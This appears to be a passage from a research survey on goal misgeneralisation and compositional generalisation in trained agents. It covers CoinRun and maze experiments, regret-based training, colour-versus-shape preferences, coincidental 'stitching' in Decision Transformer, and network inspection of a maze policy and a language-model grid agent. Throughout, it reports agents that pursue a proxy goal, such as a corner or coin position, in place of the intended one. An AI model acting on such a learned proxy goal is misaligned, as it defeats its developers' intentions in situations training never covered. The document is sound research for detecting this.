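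Other researchers control the pretraining data differently. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) uses biographies of invented people, so that the model cannot already know the facts it has to combine. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrains a model from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, so the whole pretraining distribution is known. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts, while rejection fine-tuning improved early and then levelled off. Pretraining from scratch gives the strongest control over earlier exposure, but the resulting model lacks the broad knowledge that makes pretrained models useful.

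### What robot and text tests control

The string experiments remove physics and perception. The model receives every letter directly, and a program can calculate the correct string after each function and locate the first mistake. RoboCombine and CRAFT keep cameras, contact and movement, so they are closer to practical use, but a failure has more possible causes. Supplying the correct instruction at each moment removes errors of planning and timing, but it doesn't separate errors of perception from errors of control.

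The robots learned by imitation, while the most successful string models learned from rewards, so their results do not show whether rewards would help robots recombine skills or whether combination is easier in text. A direct comparison would need to use both training methods on the same robot tasks.

Some of the start state gap remains with text. In Yuan's first stage, the functions receive strings of 3 to 10 letters. One function puts double brackets around every letter, which turns 10 letters into 50 characters, so the next function receives a string unlike any it received in training. Some of the remaining mistakes in single functions may come from such inputs. *Compositional Self-Improvement* includes a version with only the 11 functions that preserve string length, which removes one source of unfamiliar inputs. This would be hard to match on a robot, because every completed skill leaves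 the arm and the objects somewhere else.

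## Finding out which rule an agent has learned

As in the five-state world, different rules can fit the same training data and differ only in situations left out of training. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a high training score which rule an agent has learned, which is the main reason for building controlled tests.

### Cheese in the corner

For example, a mouse could be trained on a three-by-three grid where it starts in the bottom-left cell and the cheese is always in the top-right corner. The rules "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" would both lead it to the cheese every time, so they would earn the same reward however long training lasted.

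Moving the cheese tests whether the mouse has learned to seek the cheese or the corner. The cheese can move to seven other cells, excluding the start. A corner-seeking mouse that always moves up twice and then right twice passes through three of them, so it collects the cheese by accident in 43% of the tests. The table compares this mouse with two that head for the cheese, one of which gets stuck in four of the seven new layouts. Each attempt continues after the mouse finds the cheese.

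| Mouse | Finds cheese in training | Finds moved cheese | Visits the old corner in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads for the cheese | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| heads for the corner | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| heads for the cheese but often gets stuck | 100% | 43% | 0% |

Two of the mice have the same success rate for different reasons, and only the last column distinguishes them. The corner-seeking mouse can still find its way around but goes to the wrong place, while the mouse that gets stuck has lost some of that ability.

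The moved cheese is in a cell where it never appeared in training, so this is not a test of combinatorial generalisation. To make only the combination new, the designer could train the agent with the cheese in either of two corners and add a lamp that is on when the cheese is in the top right and off when it is in the bottom right. During training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner indicated by the lamp" would then earn the same reward. A test with the lamp on and the cheese in the bottom right would distinguish the two rules using only familiar elements. Most of the experiments below instead put the goal in a new place or give it a new colour. They show that training is compatible with more than one rule, but they are less direct evidence about recombination.

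### Coins, mazes and keys

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted games from the Procgen suite to control where the goal appeared. The agents learned from images, usually on 100,000 levels.

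| Game | Training | Test | Typical behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end of the level | coin in a random place | runs past the coin to the end |
| Maze I | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | goes to the corner |
| Maze II | yellow line in a random place | yellow gem and red line | goes to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

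In Maze II, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts, excluding those where the red line blocked its way to the gem. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the collected keys displayed at the edge of the screen.

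The levels varied greatly in layout, but this did not help because the coin was always in the same position. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variety. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

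### Wrong goal or lost competence

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so collecting it in many levels does not by itself show partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 56%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and continued past it, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

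Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They classed a run as a failure of competence if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and as pursuit of the wrong goal if the agent missed the coin but reached the end. They also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded trajectory τ:

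p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula adds up the probability of the trajectory under each possible goal R, and the second does the same for each "device" d. In the grid experiment, a device is a fixed response to whatever lies directly ahead. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is before the trajectory is observed. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the trajectory is more probable under the goal-directed explanation than under the device explanation.

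The researchers checked this definition with scripted trajectories on a 20-by-20 grid. Trajectories that led straight to the goal's old position had a more than 99.9% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for those that wandered at random until they met a familiar path. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, but a researcher can instead guess what the wrong goal might be and measure how well the agent achieves it, as with the visits to the old corner in the grid example.

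### Rare exceptions in training

Despite the 2% result, a few exceptions may not always be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is separating if an agent can do well on the wrong goal there while doing badly on the right one. If 1% of training levels are separating, the corner-seeking mouse still earns at least 99% of the possible reward. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so it may produce this one instead.

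This can provably happen whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The proof does not establish how likely this is, because that depends on which rule a network learns more easily.

Their remedy is to train on levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is off its route there, so a program that searches for high regret will keep choosing levels with the cheese off that route until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

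Experiments in three grid environments varied the share of separating levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in a cheese maze and in a version of Keys and Chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough for agents to learn the intended goal, so the 2% in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

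All the regret-based methods succeeded with a 1% share in the cheese maze. The strongest worked at every share above zero in all three environments, but it relied on a program that calculates the best possible return exactly. A more practical version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved so far. In Keys and Chests, one method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the reward available there.

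These methods also need access to separating levels and a reward that is correct in them. When the training distribution contained no separating levels, searching for levels with high regret helped only if the program could create separating levels by editing other levels.

### Colour, shape and training history

The choice of the yellow gem in Maze II looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this apparent preference with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. A network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one.

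When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, as if they now preferred shape. In a further test on a black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from the colour channel an agent happened to use. Agents trained in the same way differed only because of the random seed.

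Some preferences arise by chance in very few agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. A random sample of ten agents would have had a 2% chance of including it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach either one object or two different objects in succession, then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. Features of the first goal still influenced choices after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature gained influence, and the second goal's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

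Brown and Young predict these choices with a small model that gives each object a value. Training on one goal also raises the value of similar objects. If all values start at zero, another object receives this fraction of the trained goal's value:

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

Here φ lists the features of the trained goal, φ′ lists those of the other object, and S sets how much each feature counts. Suppose the goal is a red cross and S gives shape twice the weight of colour. The formula applies each weight twice, so shape counts four times as much as colour. A black cross therefore receives 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring 1/5.

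With only 57 adjustable numbers, the model fitted the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effects of order. Brown and Young trained each kind of agent with only one seed, so their findings are better evidence about general tendencies than about any single agent, given the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

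### Stitching by coincidence

An agent's success can be as misleading as its failure about which rule it has learned. Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on trajectories recorded in a five-state world, then tested it on a start and a goal that never appeared in the same trajectory. It succeeded with three of ten random seeds, which looks like occasional stitching.

The researchers then varied the state and the goal separately. The three successful networks always went up from the starting state, whatever the goal. The other seven always went right when given that goal, whatever the state. Going up happened to be correct, but a network can learn this without joining any trips.

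To remove this coincidence, the researchers made the recorded policies partly random, so that the correct action from the starting state depended on the goal. They repeated the experiment in a world with seven states.

| World | Successful seeds, original recordings | Successful seeds, coincidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Five states | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Seven states | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the seven-state world, a researcher who had only the original recordings would have concluded that Decision Transformer stitches reliably. Ghugare and colleagues believe that similar coincidences explain the low but non-zero scores of imitation methods in their region-based mazes. Their check, which is easy to apply elsewhere, is whether a network's action changes with the goal in a state where it should. If it doesn't, the network's success from that state is weak evidence of stitching.

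### What behaviour can rule out

A test can eliminate some rules but usually leaves others possible. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin might have learned to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated these rules by letting the agent pass through the wall. It continued to the right all 114 times it reached the wall, which is evidence that the wall wasn't its goal.

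The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether the coin was present made no clear difference to those values. The part of the network that chose actions had apparently learned something different from the part that estimated values, so a single goal may not explain everything in such an agent.

Adding more tests does not remove the problem entirely. Even after trying the cheese in six of the seven cells, a researcher cannot exclude the rule "go to the cheese unless it is in the seventh". To dismiss this rule, the researcher must assume that the agent behaves regularly.

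Brown and Young tested one such assumption. They gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. After fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. A limited number of tests can therefore be enough to predict most results for untested combinations.

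Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, offers stronger guarantees but requires stronger assumptions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how to choose a series of environments that narrows down the possible rewards. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically enough. But such results assume that the agent pursues the same reward competently in every environment, which would not be true of the mouse that gets stuck.

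Competence in the original environment is not enough to identify an agent's rule either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. They construct two internal models that match the same patient records exactly but differ once another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment then works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the records which model the system uses, or predict which treatment it will choose. They also prove that observers can sometimes rule out a decision, which is easier when the new condition was already common in the records.

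### Inspecting the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. The researchers tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, so neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behavior well. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome 82% of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

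They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and in 11 of these the high values followed the position of the cheese. To see whether the network uses this information, they replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

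Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. The behavioural tests had shown when the agent tended to go to the cheese, and these experiments identified part of the mechanism. They are also evidence against the explanation that the agent ignores distant cheese simply because the network fails to detect it.

Moving the real cheese influenced the agent more than editing all 11 channels did, so the inspection must have missed other parts of the network that track the cheese. The 11% figure suggests that the channels also carry other information.

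Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used both kinds of evidence to study GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through a grid described in text. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Behaviour alone does not show whether the model treated the key as a goal or misjudged the route.

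The researchers also trained probes, which are small models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A researcher can therefore check whether a wrong move would have been right if the map were accurate. However, a probe only shows that the network contains the information. Replacing internal values, as Mini and colleagues did, gives better evidence that the network uses it.

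Some policies are easier to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy as a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the current state. During training, the goal was always in the top-right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. Reading the tree revealed that the policy depended on this layout before any test did, and the agent then got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck could also be a loss of competence. Recording whether the agent still reached the old corner would help distinguish the two.
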